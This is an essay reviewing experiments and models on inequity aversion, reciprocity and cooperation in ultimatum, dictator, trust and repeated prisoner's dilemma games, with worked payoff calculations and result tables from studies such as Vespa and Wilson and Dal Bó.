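In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) pair a permanent offerer with a permanent accepter. In each round, the offerer makes a high or low offer and the accepter simultaneously makes a high or low demand. The high amount, h, is half the pie, and the low amount, l, is close to zero. The deal fails only when a low offer meets a high demand. Each player can react only to the other's last move. Fair players always choose high and unfair players always choose low. "Compliers" choose high in the first round and then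 copy their partner's previous move.

Let the pie be $10 and the low amount 50 cents. Two compliers take $5 each in every round. If an unfair offerer replaces one of them, the first deal fails and she loses the $5 she would have had. But the complying accepter then copies her and settles for 50 cents, so she keeps $9.50 in every later round, $4.50 more than by sharing. Being unfair pays if she can expect more than 1.11 later rounds. In general, it pays if γ is above

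γ_c = (1 − h)/(1 − l),

which is 0.53 here, or an expected game length of about 2.1 rounds.

The same ratio gave the two-thirds limit in Nowak and colleagues' game with offers of $4 and $1. In both cases, it is how often responders must accept a low offer for it to earn the proposer as much as a high one. The acceptances in the earlier game came from many responders who accepted low offers, whereas here they come from a single responder who gives in after the first round.

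An accepter who always demands half rejects any lower offer, so an unfair offerer earns nothing from her however long the game lasts. Demanding half can be in her interest even if she cares only about money. Suppose she has been demanding only 50 cents from a complier, who has therefore offered her that amount. If she switches to demanding half, she loses 50 cents now but gets $5 in each later round, which is worthwhile if γ is above 0.1.

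Below the critical value, a complying offerer paired with either a complying or a fair accepter can resist a pair of always-unfair players. Above it, only the pairing with a fair accepter can. But as long as offers are high, fair and complying accepters earn the same, so complying accepters can drift into the population, as Nowak's soft players did. In long games, unfair offerers can then exploit them.

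Mandal and colleagues also simulated evolution for 100,000 generations, starting with only unfair players. With 50 offerers and 50 accepters and strong selection, the two fair pairs predominated at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.9, pairs of compliers almost vanished, unfair pairs were more common and overall fairness was lower. When selection was weak, game length made little difference.

This reverses the usual result that longer relationships favour cooperation, but it depends heavily on both players moving simultaneously. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the accepter sees the offer before responding. A complying accepter would then take the 50 cents at once, the unfair offerer would lose nothing in the first round, and a pair of compliers would be vulnerable at any game length. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but the advantage of having a tough accepter doesn't depend on simultaneous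 moves.

In the related model by Patra and colleagues, the offerer does move first. She owns a resource that is either full or depleted, and a depleted one yields a smaller pie. Any agreement depletes a full resource, whether or not the split is fair. If the resource regrows fast, it is full again after one round whatever the players do, but if it regrows slowly, it recovers only after a round without an agreement.

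With fast regrowth, fairness stayed high across nearly all values of γ and population sizes. With slow regrowth and large populations, the players often failed to agree when the resource was depleted, which let it recover. They could then divide the larger resource equally, which depleted it again. Patra and colleagues call the failed deals spite, since both players give up money in that round.

Over several rounds, though, both players can gain. Suppose the full resource yields $10 and the depleted one $4. If the players share $4 in every round, each gets $2 per round. If they skip every depleted round, each alternates between nothing and $5, which averages $2.50. If the resource starts depleted, skipping is better when γ is above two thirds. Skipping then looks more like letting the resource recover than like spite. Unlike in Mazzolini and Celani's model, the link between states here rewards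 waiting, and offers are equal because accepters refuse anything less.

Computer agents that learn by trial and error can also arrive at equal offers. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that pairs of agents do so in repeated ultimatum games if they retain much of their past experience and weight future rewards heavily. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let the agents' learning goals evolve along with their strategies. In many games, learners who sought a high total payoff and a small gap between players' payoffs displaced purely selfish learners, provided that goals changed more slowly than strategies. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had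 earlier built guilt and envy into learning agents and found that both could help groups cooperate.

### Not knowing whether you will meet again

People also repay gifts and punish unfairness in anonymous one-shot encounters, which Fehr and Henrich call strong reciprocity. *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) argues that selection for ordinary reciprocity is enough to produce such generosity. In its simulations, some pairs meet once and others repeatedly, and each agent has only unreliable cues about which kind of encounter it is in. An agent either defects throughout or starts by cooperating and then copies its partner. Agents evolved to cooperate often even when the cues indicated that the encounter was probably one-shot.

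The two possible mistakes have very different costs. An agent who takes a one-shot encounter for a repeated one wastes a single favour. An agent who takes a repeated encounter for a one-shot one may lose a whole series of exchanges. Suppose a favour costs c and is worth b to the partner, a fraction x of partners start by cooperating, and P is the probability that the encounter is one-shot. If it isn't, each round leads to another with probability γ. Cooperating at the start then pays if

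(1 − P) × x × (b − c) × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

With c = $1, b = $3, γ = 0.9 and partners who all start by cooperating, the left side is $18 × (1 − P), so an agent should cooperate unless it is more than 94 percent sure that it will never see the partner again. If only half of partners start by cooperating, the threshold is still 89 percent. A participant who believes an experimenter's promise of anonymity may still have feelings that evolved when no such promise was reliable.

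The argument is weaker for equal sharing. When someone hands over part of a fixed sum, b equals c, so the left side of the condition is zero and no amount of uncertainty makes the gift worthwhile. The argument therefore applies most directly to exchanges like the trust game, where b is greater than c. To explain why a dictator gives a stranger $5 out of $10, we must also assume either that people are just as generous when a transfer creates no net gain, or that the recipient usually needed the money more.

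In *Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation, but Demonstrates the Benefits of a Norm Psychology*, Zefferman (2014) objected that the model assumes cooperating is the best thing to do in a repeated encounter. Repeated games have many equilibria, and in some of them cooperating from the start is a mistake. In his view, selection would have favoured an ability to learn the norms of one's own society, and behaviour in one-shot games reflects those norms.

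An equilibrium of the kind he has in mind is easy to construct. Suppose everyone defects at the first meeting, ignores what happened there, and starts cooperating at the second. A second meeting proves that the encounter isn't one-shot, so nobody has to guess. Regular partners lose only the gains from the first round, but anyone who helps a stranger at the first meeting pays $1 and gets nothing back. Only regular partners would cooperate in such a population. If everyone instead retaliates against defection at the first meeting, as in Delton and colleagues' simulations, it is better to start by helping. Uncertainty about meeting again doesn't determine which of these conventions a population will have.

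Delton and colleagues' asymmetry still holds wherever people expect a favour at the first meeting, and Zefferman mainly objects to treating that expectation as universal. The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people everywhere inherited the same bias, one-shot generosity should appear in every society and weaken as the evidence against another meeting gets stronger. If people learn local norms, generosity should vary between societies even when that evidence is the same.

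## Experiments that remove the future

A one-shot dictator game gives a selfish player no reason to share. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled more than a hundred of these experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything.

Most people therefore share something even when sharing can't affect any later payoff, but only about one in six shares equally. The largest group, about 42 percent, gave some amount other than nothing or half, which the basic Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain.

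### The same dictators with different options

Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, found that giving depends a good deal on the menu of choices, though small changes to the menu shouldn't matter much if people care only about final payoffs. When 27 students could divide $10 in six ways, 56 percent kept everything and 15 percent gave half. Another 28 students could give only half or nothing, and 93 percent of them gave nothing. Bolton and colleagues explain this with the "I'm-no-saint" hypothesis that a person who would like to give $2, but has to choose between $0 and $5, picks the option that favours herself. When the choice was between giving $4 and $5, the proportion who gave half was still no higher than in the six-way version.

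An experimenter who gave people only the two options in Mazzolini and Celani's model would therefore record many moderately generous people as selfish.

Bolton and colleagues also had 25 dictators divide $1 with each of ten recipients. In total these dictators gave about as much as those who divided $10 once, but 13 of the 25 treated their recipients differently, mostly in no clear pattern. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person dislikes being ahead of each other individual, and so has no reason to favour one anonymous stranger over another. These dictators seem to have decided how much of the $10 to give away and then distributed it arbitrarily. But the sums were tiny, and the dictators may not have thought equal treatment worth the trouble.

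Giving also falls when dictators can take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel reported no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the same studies, questioned how Engel had coded the option, and found a substantial effect. The payoff-based models can't easily explain this drop. A dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should like taking $2 even less, so the new option shouldn't change her gift. The drop makes more sense if people are trying to avoid the meanest choice, because giving nothing is no longer the meanest when they can take.

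### Who might be watching

Choices in a one-round game can still affect a player's later income. In most experiments the players don't know each other's identity, but the experimenter knows what each of them did. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suggested that students may expect to be invited to fewer paid experiments if they make a greedy choice. If so, giving money to a stranger helps protect their future income. Students may also not want the experimenter to think they are greedy.

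Hoffman and colleagues designed a "double-blind" procedure to remove both reasons. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator pocketed any ten of the twenty pieces and sealed up the rest, so every envelope felt equally thick. Two of the fourteen envelopes held only paper, so a recipient who found no money couldn't be sure the dictator had chosen to leave none.

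Two thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and two gave half. In an ordinary $10 game that Forsythe and colleagues had run, 79 percent gave something and 20 percent gave half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mainly out of concern for what others may think or do, and much less from a private taste for fairness.

Bolton and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of anonymity. They ran two versions of the game with very similar instructions and hid the dictators' choices from the experimenter in only one. Giving was slightly higher when choices were hidden. They suspect that the wording of the instructions, which varied between laboratories, caused much of the earlier difference. More than half of their dictators kept everything even when the experimenter could see their choices. That left less room for anonymity to reduce giving, but it also supports their point that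 something other than being observed affected giving.

One possible explanation is that giving depends on who seems to own the money. Forsythe and colleagues told each pair that the $10 was "provisionally allocated" to both of them. Hoffman and colleagues ran a version in which the dictator was a "seller" who named a price and had earned the role by doing well in a quiz. Only 4 percent gave $4 and nobody gave $5, although the experimenter could see every choice. They also describe earlier experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer, in which two people bargained face to face over $14. If they failed to agree, one of them, the controller, could take $12. When the controller was picked by chance, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller gave up $5. When the controller had won the role in a contest, and the instructions stressed this, only 4 of 22 pairs split it evenly.

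Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, noted that dictators under complete anonymity still shared in about 40 percent of cases, and tested whether they would share money they had earned by answering test questions. About 95 percent of the anonymous dictators who had earned their money gave nothing. A person who disliked being ahead would dislike it just as much with earned money, unless she thought she deserved to be ahead. Much of what looks like a dislike of unequal payoffs in the standard game may therefore be a belief that neither player has a better claim to a windfall.

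The randomised response technique gives dictators more anonymity than a sealed envelope. A private random event determines what some people do, so nobody who sees a particular result can tell whether the person chose it. In two experiments with 290 participants, reported in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited* (Franzen and Pointner, 2012), the technique reduced giving to negligible amounts, well below the level under the usual double-blind procedure. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators behaved similarly when a small gift could be attributed to chance.

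Winking (2014) found little sign that dictators give to win the recipient's good opinion. He varied whether recipients learned of every donation, none, only donations of zero, or only positive ones. Dictators who kept the money felt more shame when the recipient would know, yet hiding the game from recipients barely changed what dictators gave. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that dictators may give to show what sort of person they are, whether to the experimenter, the recipient or possibly themselves. If that is right, no experiment can remove every observer, because dictators always know what they gave.

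### When people don't know it is an experiment

Someone in a laboratory who receives $10 and a form asking how much to give away may reasonably infer that the experiment is about giving. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, avoided this problem by approaching people at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man who claimed to be leaving town handed them casino chips he had no time to cash, while another person working with the researchers stood nearby. Nobody shared any chips with this stranger, even when the man suggested splitting them. Participants did give in a comparison experiment where they knew they were being studied, which used the same currency and population and anonymity similar to that of Hoffman and colleagues.

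Stoop (2014), in *From the lab to the field*, found instead that people in their own homes were about as generous as participants in the laboratory. He delivered transparent envelopes containing cash to the wrong households, whose members could keep the money or pass it on to the person named on the envelope. Whether people knew they were in a study made little difference.

The two results are compatible because the studies differed in whose money it was. The casino chips were a gift to the person at the bus stop, and the stranger had no claim to them. The cash in the envelope belonged to somebody else, so keeping it was closer to theft than to a lack of generosity. Stoop's households may have been honest without caring about inequality. Neither study supports the idea that people routinely give half of each windfall to whoever is nearby, as a strong and general dislike of being ahead would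 imply.

### Refusing money to no effect

Rejections in one-shot ultimatum games have long been the best evidence that people will pay to avoid unfair outcomes even when they can't benefit later. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may want to close the gap or to punish the proposer. In the impunity game, rejecting can do neither, because the responder loses her $2 but the proposer still keeps the $8.

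Rejecting an offer of 2 in this game makes the inequality worse, because the responder gets nothing and the proposer still keeps 8. With Fehr-Schmidt preferences, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and rejecting is worth −8α, where α ≥ 0 measures how much she dislikes having less than the proposer. She should therefore accept at any value of α. A responder who wants to repay unkindness should accept too, since rejecting doesn't hurt the proposer.

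Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where the proposer never learned that the responder could refuse, so a rejection couldn't send a message. Yamagishi and colleagues attribute these rejections to emotions that commit people to act consistently. Although rejecting this offer costs the responder $2, someone who reliably gets angry at unfair treatment, without stopping to calculate, may gain from it over a lifetime.

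By this measure, about half of the rejections in the ordinary game could come from people who would refuse the money even if it changed nothing for the proposer. Economists who infer α from those rejections treat all of them as attempts to reduce inequality. The difference between the two games still suggests that many responders care about how a rejection affects the proposer, whether they want to retaliate or to equalize payoffs.

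Proposers appear to take into account whether a rejection can cost them money. Bolton and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bolton and Zwick in which proposers chose between an equal split of $4 and one that favoured themselves. In the last five of ten rounds, each with a new partner, every proposer in the impunity game chose the unequal split. In the ultimatum game, where a rejection would have cost them money, 30 percent of games ended with an unequal split that the responder accepted. When players made the same ultimatum choices hidden from the experimenter, the figure was 46 percent. Fear of rejection therefore did more to keep offers equal than being observed did.

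The Inequity Game is a better test of whether people dislike inequality when no one is to blame for it, because an experimenter sets the division and a rejection leaves both people with nothing. In *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality in a task designed for children* (McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken, 2022), 104 pairs of adult strangers played it in a public square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Adults rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner whether they played for sweets or for tokens worth money, but they rejected divisions that gave them more only when they played for sweets.

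The money result fits the common finding that people mind being behind more than being ahead. But the players sat face to face, so someone who accepted the larger pile of sweets did so in front of the person who got less. Politeness could explain why adults turned down a few extra sweets, and an adult loses very little by giving up sweets. The pattern isn't very stable either. In an earlier study that also used sweets, McAuliffe and other colleagues found that adults rarely rejected anything and were more likely to reject when they were ahead.

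### Punishing a thief who is still poorer

A person who has lost money to a cheat usually also ends up with less than the cheat, so it is hard to tell whether the loss or the inequality makes her angry. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated the two motives by varying how much money the cheat started with. They recruited 560 people online. One player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to reduce the taker's money by 30 cents. The game ended there, so punishing couldn't improve anybody's later behaviour.

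| Victim's and taker's money at the start | After the taking | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 10 cents | 50 and 30 | 40 and 0 |
| 70 and 30 cents | 50 and 50 | 40 and 20 |
| 70 and 70 cents | 50 and 90 | 40 and 60 |

The victim loses the same 20 cents in every row, but she ends up with less than the taker only in the last one. That was also the only row in which people punished takers significantly more often than they punished partners who had taken nothing.

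The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts this. In the last row, punishing costs the victim 10 cents and narrows the gap from 40 cents to 20, so it is worthwhile if α is above 1/2. In the other rows, punishing puts the victim further ahead, so a victim who dislikes inequality has no reason to do it. The formula doesn't explain why about 12 percent of players also punished partners who had taken nothing, even though this cost them money and increased inequality.

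Raihani and McAuliffe conclude that people punish because they dislike being behind, not because of the loss itself. The experiment supports this if "reciprocity" means retaliating for a loss regardless of the circumstances. But victims may not regard all three thefts as equally wrong. Someone with 10 cents who takes 20 from someone with 70 makes the division fairer, an excuse that a thief who started with as much as the victim doesn't have. Victims who judge intentions and punish only unjustified thefts would therefore produce the same pattern, as in Falk and Fischbacher's model, where the payoff gap is part of what makes an act unkind. Bone and Raihani later attributed punishment to both motives in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* (2015).

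### Passing a kindness on

Experiments on punishment deal with people who have less. Comparing inequity aversion with other motives for giving helps show whether it also makes people generous. Chuan and Zhang (2025) made this comparison in *Pay it forward*, where three anonymous players online could pass each other chips worth $1. Each chip passed became two. The first player could give to the second and the second to the third, but nobody could give anything back, so no gift could earn its giver a return.

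In the treatment games, if the first player gave, the three players had 2, 3 and 0 chips. In a control game, they started with 2, 3 and 0, and the first player had no decision to make. The second player faced the same choice in both cases, either to keep the 3 chips or to pass one on so that everybody had 2. In the control game, 45 percent passed a chip on, compared with 53 to 54 percent after receiving a gift.

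Inequality can't explain that difference, because the payoffs are identical. In the three-player version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which averages the gaps with the other two players, keeping is worth 3 − 2β and giving is worth 2, so the second player gives if β is above 1/2, whoever gave her the chips. The extra giving fits the form of indirect reciprocity in which people who have been treated well treat someone else well.

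In one of the games, the second player could still give away her only chip after the first player had kept her chips, and 23 percent did. This left her with nothing and the others with 3 and 2. No inequity-averse player would do that, so those who did must have had another reason, such as altruism. The drop from 45 to 23 percent doesn't measure resentment alone, because giving away one's last chip is a bigger sacrifice than giving away one of three.

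Dislike of inequality may even have discouraged people from starting a chain. A first player could expect her gift to travel further than a gift in the control game, but only 39 to 40 percent of first players gave. Giving left her with 2 chips, and nearly half the time the next player would keep 3 and end up ahead of her. With the average α of 0.47 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, she should give only if her β is above about 0.55, slightly more than the 0.50 the second player needs.

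Chuan and Zhang then measured the share of people whose complete set of choices a model could explain. A model with altruism, indirect reciprocity and inequity aversion explained 90 percent. Removing altruism lowered this to 30 percent and removing reciprocity lowered it to 70 percent, but removing inequity aversion lowered it only to 88 percent. Passing a chip created a new one in this experiment, which gives altruists more reason to be generous than dividing a fixed sum does. Still, the decision to keep 3 chips or make everyone equal was a good opportunity for guilt to affect choices, and including inequity aversion in the model helped explain few additional people.

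### Returning the same share to rich and poor

The trust game, also called the investment game, offers another such opportunity if the players begin with different amounts. In *No evidence of inequality aversion in the investment game*, Rodriguez-Lara (2018) analysed the choices of 48 second movers who played four rounds, each with a new partner. Each player started a round with 10 or 40 tokens.

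Suppose the first mover sends 10 tokens, which become 30. If both started with 10, she now has nothing and the second mover has 40, so he must return 20 to equalize their payoffs. If she started with 40 and he with 10, she has 30 left and he has 40, so returning 5 is enough. If she started with 10 and he with 40, even returning all 30 leaves her behind. Someone who wants equal final payoffs should return very different amounts in these three cases.

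The second movers returned an average of 22 percent of the tripled money whether they had started out poorer or richer than their partner. Among those who returned anything, the most common share was a third, which repaid exactly what the first mover had sent. Rodriguez-Lara compared pairs of rounds in which inequity aversion predicted a change, and the change went in the predicted direction only 38 percent of the time. Selfishness or simple repayment described more than 95 percent of the second movers better than a wish for equality did.

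The result is strong evidence against the idea that second movers compare everything both players own, but weaker evidence against the idea that they care about equality in a narrower sense. As Rodriguez-Lara points out, second movers may not have felt responsible for the starting amounts and may have considered only how to divide the money that the first mover's trust had created. Even so, a third isn't an equal share of that money. It matches the repayment rule "give back what she gave you", which someone can follow without considering the final payoffs.

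### Habit or preference

Someone who leaves $5 for a stranger in a sealed envelope isn't doing it to get a favour later. She may still be acting out of habit, as Binmore argues, and even complete anonymity can't rule this out, because people can follow habits when nobody is watching.

*Game theory and human evolution* (Hagen and Hammerstein, 2006) makes the related argument that people have rarely had to deal with strangers in complete isolation from the rest of their lives, so they may not respond to an experimenter's description of such a situation as a theorist would. They look for cues about what kind of interaction they are in and act accordingly. This would explain why a dictator gives less once she is a "seller" who has earned her position. But unless we specify in advance which cues trigger which habit, the argument could explain almost any result, because we can always find a familiar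 situation that matches it.

Fehr and Henrich argue the opposite, that people know when an encounter is one-shot and still care about fairness. Like Fehr and Schmidt, they point out that people behave differently once they can gain a reputation. They also argue that our ancestors met people they were unlikely to see again, and that mistaking such a person for a regular partner could be harmful. The evolutionary models in the previous section show that mistaking a regular partner for someone they wouldn't meet again could be even more harmful.

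The evidence about reputation is less decisive than Fehr and Henrich suggest. A person can notice that an encounter is less likely to be repeated without treating the probability as zero. Suppose she behaves as if γ were 0.3 when told it is 0, and as if it were 0.8 when told it is 0.9. She will cooperate more in the repeated game, as Fehr and Henrich observe, but will also be too generous in the one-shot game out of habit. To tell the two views apart, we need to know whether experience changes one-shot behaviour.

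If people are generous by mistake, as the habit view holds, they should become less so with practice. Cooperation did fall with practice in the shortest games that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled. In Rodriguez-Lara's data, the share that second movers returned also fell, by about three percentage points per round, even though they met a new partner each time. But people who enjoy cooperating with cooperators will also stop when they meet defectors, even if they understand the rules, and this could also explain at least the first decline.

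Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested the idea more directly by giving people different habits. They randomly assigned participants to long or short repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the long games the chance of another round, γ, was 7/8, so a pair could expect eight rounds and cooperation could be profitable. In the short games γ was 1/8, for an expected 1.14 rounds, and defection usually earned more. Everyone then played one-shot games, including a dictator game, with no later contact.

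People who had first played the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness in the one-shot games. Both groups played the same one-shot games, so their earlier experience must have caused the difference. A fixed taste for equality would not have produced it. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on intuition rather than deliberation, as one would expect of a habit.

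Another possible explanation is that the people in the long games had just been treated well. Chuan and Zhang's participants became more generous to a third person after a single gift from someone else, and they had no time to form a habit. Some of Peysakhovich and Rand's participants may likewise have been passing kindness on. An experimenter could separate habit from indirect reciprocity by having some people play long games against partners who defect. These participants would learn that the encounters are repeated without receiving any kindness, so if they still gave more afterwards, indirect reciprocity could not be the reason.

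Even if the evidence clearly supported the habit view, one-shot generosity would still be real. Someone who learned to share because it once paid, and who now shares knowing that it won't, has a preference for sharing in the ordinary sense that she gives up money to do it. In practice, the views differ on how long this generosity should last. If Binmore is right, it should fade among people who spend enough time in situations where sharing never pays, whereas Fehr and Henrich would expect a good part of it to remain.

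## Experiments that change whether today's choice affects tomorrow

One-shot games end the relationship, so they remove all the reasons to invest in a partner together. An experimenter can instead keep the same two people together and let chance decide what they face next. In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, Vespa and Wilson (2019) did this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose stakes change from round to round. Their players choose whether to cooperate, not how to divide something, but the experiment closely parallels the randomised link in Mazzolini and Celani's model.

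### Three rules for the next round

Each pair plays in either a low state, with small payoffs, or a high state, with larger ones. After every round, the game continues with probability γ = 0.75. The high state has an easy and a difficult version. Vespa and Wilson set each player's payoffs, in cents, as follows.

| Choices | Low state | High state, easy | High state, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 | 180 | 180 |
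| You defect, partner cooperates | 125 | 250 | 300 |
| You cooperate, partner defects | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| Both defect | 60 | 150 | 150 |

The difficult version raises the reward for defecting on a cooperator by 50 cents and takes the same amount from the cooperator.

Vespa and Wilson then varied how the pair moves from one state to another. Under the choice rule, the pair starts in the low state, moves to the high state once both cooperate, and falls back only if both defect. Under the lottery rule, the pair also starts in the low state, but a fair lottery picks the state in every later round. Under the fixed rule, a lottery picks the state at the start, and the pair stays in it for the whole game. The decoupling probability from the earlier sections is η = 0 under the choice rule and η = 1 under the lottery rule.

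The players were 252 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each played 15 games under one rule and one version, with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

### What a defection costs

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both always defect. A player in the high state can gain 70 cents today by defecting in the easy version, or 120 cents in the difficult one. Her later loss depends on the rule.

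Under the lottery rule, later rounds pay an average of 140 cents if the pair keeps cooperating and 105 if both defect. If cooperation gives way to mutual defection, a player loses 35 cents a round. She can expect three more rounds, so her expected loss is 105 cents. Under the fixed rule, she loses 30 cents a round, or 90 in total.

The choice rule makes defection far more expensive. The pair stays in the high state for one more round, because only one of them defected, and each earns 150 cents there instead of 180. After that they drop to the low state and earn 60 cents a round instead of 180. The expected loss is

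0.75 × 30 + 2.25 × 120 = 292.5 cents,

where 2.25 is the expected number of rounds after the next one.

In the easy version, the later loss exceeds the gain of 70 cents under all three rules, so selfish players can sustain full cooperation. In the difficult version, it exceeds the gain of 120 cents only under the choice rule. Selfish players in the difficult version therefore have a reason to behave differently when a lottery replaces their choices.

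The same calculation works for a partial link. If a fair lottery replaces the players' choices with probability η, a defection in the high state costs 292.5 − 187.5η cents later on, which falls below 120 cents once η passes 0.92. This limit is much higher than the one third at which Mazzolini and Celani's memoryless players stop sharing in the running example, because the players here have memory. Vespa and Wilson tested only η = 0 and η = 1, so their results can't show whether cooperation would fall steadily as η rises or drop abruptly near the limit.

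### What the players did

The percentages below come from the last five games, when the players had some experience.

| Rule | Easy, both states | Difficult, both states | Easy, high state | Difficult, high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 63 | 61 | 76 | 61 |
| Lottery | 56 | 38 | 48 | 26 |
| Fixed | 60 | 35 | 56 | 21 |

Raising the temptation to defect hardly changed overall cooperation under the choice rule, but lowered it by 18 percentage points under the lottery rule and 25 under the fixed rule. Pairs under the choice rule spent more time in the high state, which could have distorted the comparison with the other two rules. When Vespa and Wilson reweighted the data to correct for this, cooperation in the difficult version was 36 percent under the lottery rule and 32 percent under the fixed rule, so the gap between them and the choice rule remained.

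In the easy version, a defection in the high state costs nearly three times as much under the choice rule as under the lottery rule, yet cooperation was only 7 points higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in these last games. The players seem to have responded much more to whether cooperation could pay at all than to how well it paid. If people treat sharing the same way, an experimenter could weaken the link between sharing and future income a good deal before seeing any effect.

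Players also cooperated less in situations where cooperation still made sense. Under the fixed rule, low-state games have the same payoffs in the easy and difficult versions. Yet by the end of the session, both players cooperated in the first round of 55 percent of these games in the easy version and 32 percent in the difficult one. The players' very first decisions showed no such gap. The more high-state games a player had played, the less likely she was to cooperate in the low state later, even with a new partner. This looks like the habits that Peysakhovich and Rand created with long and short games.

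Something similar happened within relationships under the lottery rule. Vespa and Wilson looked at pairs in the low state in the fifth round whose members had both cooperated in the first. In the easy version, 79 percent of these pairs were still cooperating, against 43 percent in the difficult version. Selfish players could have agreed to cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, but many pairs didn't manage to do this. The total fall in cooperation therefore overstates how much cooperation was directly unprofitable.

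### The lottery leaves memory intact

The lottery rule removed players' influence over the next state but left direct reciprocity in place. Players could still reward or punish their partners, and routinely did. Among those who cooperated in the first round of the easy version, more than 90 percent cooperated again if their partner had also cooperated, compared with only about 15 to 22 percent if their partner had defected.

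The link between choices and the next state also worked differently in Vespa and Wilson's experiment than in the sharing model. Mazzolini and Celani's players share even without memory, because a hungry partner can't gather. Vespa and Wilson chose payoffs for which selfish players without memory would defect in both states under all three rules. If a player's partner cooperates unconditionally in the high state, the player can defect every time and stay in that state. Letting choices change the state helps cooperation only because players then lose more when cooperation ends.

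The earlier *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (Vespa and Wilson, 2015) tests the state link more directly. It used the same low state, but its high state pays each player 200 cents if both cooperate and 190 if both defect. When players' choices move the state, even memoryless players should cooperate in the low state, since that takes them to the high one. Cooperation was about 75 percent in the low state and, late in the session, just over 50 percent in the high state. When chance moved the state instead, cooperation fell to about 30 percent in the low state and under 10 percent in the high one. The chances of moving roughly matched how the state had changed when players controlled it, so cooperation didn't fall because players saw the high state less often.

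Part of the fall may still have come from the changing state itself. In the 2015 experiment, players cooperated more when the state was fixed than when it changed by chance, although they couldn't influence it in either case. In the later experiment, however, the lottery and fixed rules gave similar results.

### The remaining 26 percent

In the difficult version under the lottery rule, players still cooperated 26 percent of the time in the high state, where no selfish strategy can sustain cooperation. Guilt is one possible reason. A player who defects on a cooperator in that state earns 120 cents more than she would by cooperating and ends up 275 cents ahead of the other player. With Fehr-Schmidt preferences, she would rather cooperate even with no future rounds if β, which measures her dislike of being ahead, is above 120/275, or about 0.44.

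A player needs much less guilt, measured by β, to cooperate when defecting can reduce her future payoffs. The threat of losing 105 cents later offsets most of the gain from defecting, so a β of 15/275, or about 0.05, is enough. The average β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.33, and even in strategic games it is 0.11. If most players had values close to these, full cooperation would also have been an equilibrium under the lottery rule.

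Cooperation fell anyway, which counts against the idea that ordinary levels of guilt reliably keep people cooperating once it no longer pays. But it doesn't show that the players felt no guilt. A player who expects her partner to defect has no reason to feel guilty about defecting too. If she cooperates alone in the difficult version, she gets 25 cents while her partner gets $3, a bad outcome for someone who dislikes getting less than others. Some players may have been willing to cooperate if their partners did, but not trusted them to do so.

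The players who cooperated may also have wanted to raise the total payoff. In the difficult high state, cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 120 cents and gives the partner 155 cents more. The pair earns 360 cents in total if both cooperate, 325 if one defects and 300 if both defect. Dividing a fixed amount of food doesn't change the total, so a concern for the total can explain cooperation in this game but not an equal split of food.

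An experiment closer to sharing would have one player divide 10 units with a partner, either 5–5 or 7.5–2.5, and a partner who received only 2.5 would be unable to produce anything next time. With an announced probability η, a random draw would replace this effect of the portion. Removing reciprocity as well would require the precautions described in the section on reciprocity. Vespa and Wilson knew of no earlier experiment that had varied the transition rule, even in studies of cooperation.

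### Known and unknown endings

When players know which round is the last, their choices in that round can't affect later rounds, but they still have the same partner and a shared history. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a known, fixed length. In the random games, γ was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so they lasted one, two or four rounds on average, matching the lengths of the fixed games. The 390 students never met the same partner in two games.

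| Game and round | Cooperation with a random ending | Cooperation with a known ending |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 9% | 10% |
| Two rounds expected or known, first round | 31% | 13% |
| Four rounds expected or known, first round | 46% | 35% |
| Four rounds expected or known, fourth round | 35% | 11% |

These figures leave out each player's first three games of each type. Players cooperated less from the start when they knew which round would be the last, and by the last of four rounds they cooperated about as rarely as strangers meeting once. The two columns would look alike if people cooperated more only because they expected to deal with each other for longer.

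By the last round, many players had a partner who had already defected, so they had no recent kindness to return. The low figure for that round therefore doesn't show that hardly anyone returns kindness for its own sake. To measure intrinsic reciprocity, we would need to know how players act in the last round when their partner cooperated in the round before.

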